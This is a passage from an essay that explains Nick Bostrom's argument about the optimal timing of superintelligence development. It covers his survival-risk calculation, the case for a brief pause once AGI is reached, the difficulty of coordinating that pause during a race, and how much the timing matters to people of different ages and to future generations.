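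The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence, counting only the interests of people already alive. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some such advance. In one illustration, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Developing it would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − 40 / 1,400, or about 97%.

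That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, so it isn't an argument for racing, despite sounding like one. When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, the best course under many of his assumptions is to get to AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects a pause to be most useful at that point because researchers would have the real system to study, and Amodei makes a similar argument. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

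A brief pause at the last moment is the hardest kind to arrange in a race, because the developer that has just built AGI is the most tempted to use it and its rivals are probably close behind. Bostrom's recommendation therefore depends on the arrangements that Amodei and the July signatories want, which developers would have to put in place before anyone has AGI.

People also have very different stakes in the timing. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within a year, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk by more than four percentage points, while a far smaller reduction would be enough for a healthy child. Counting people who haven't been born can justify much longer delays. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered the enormous number of people who might live if humanity spread through space, and calculated that lowering the risk of extinction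 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.
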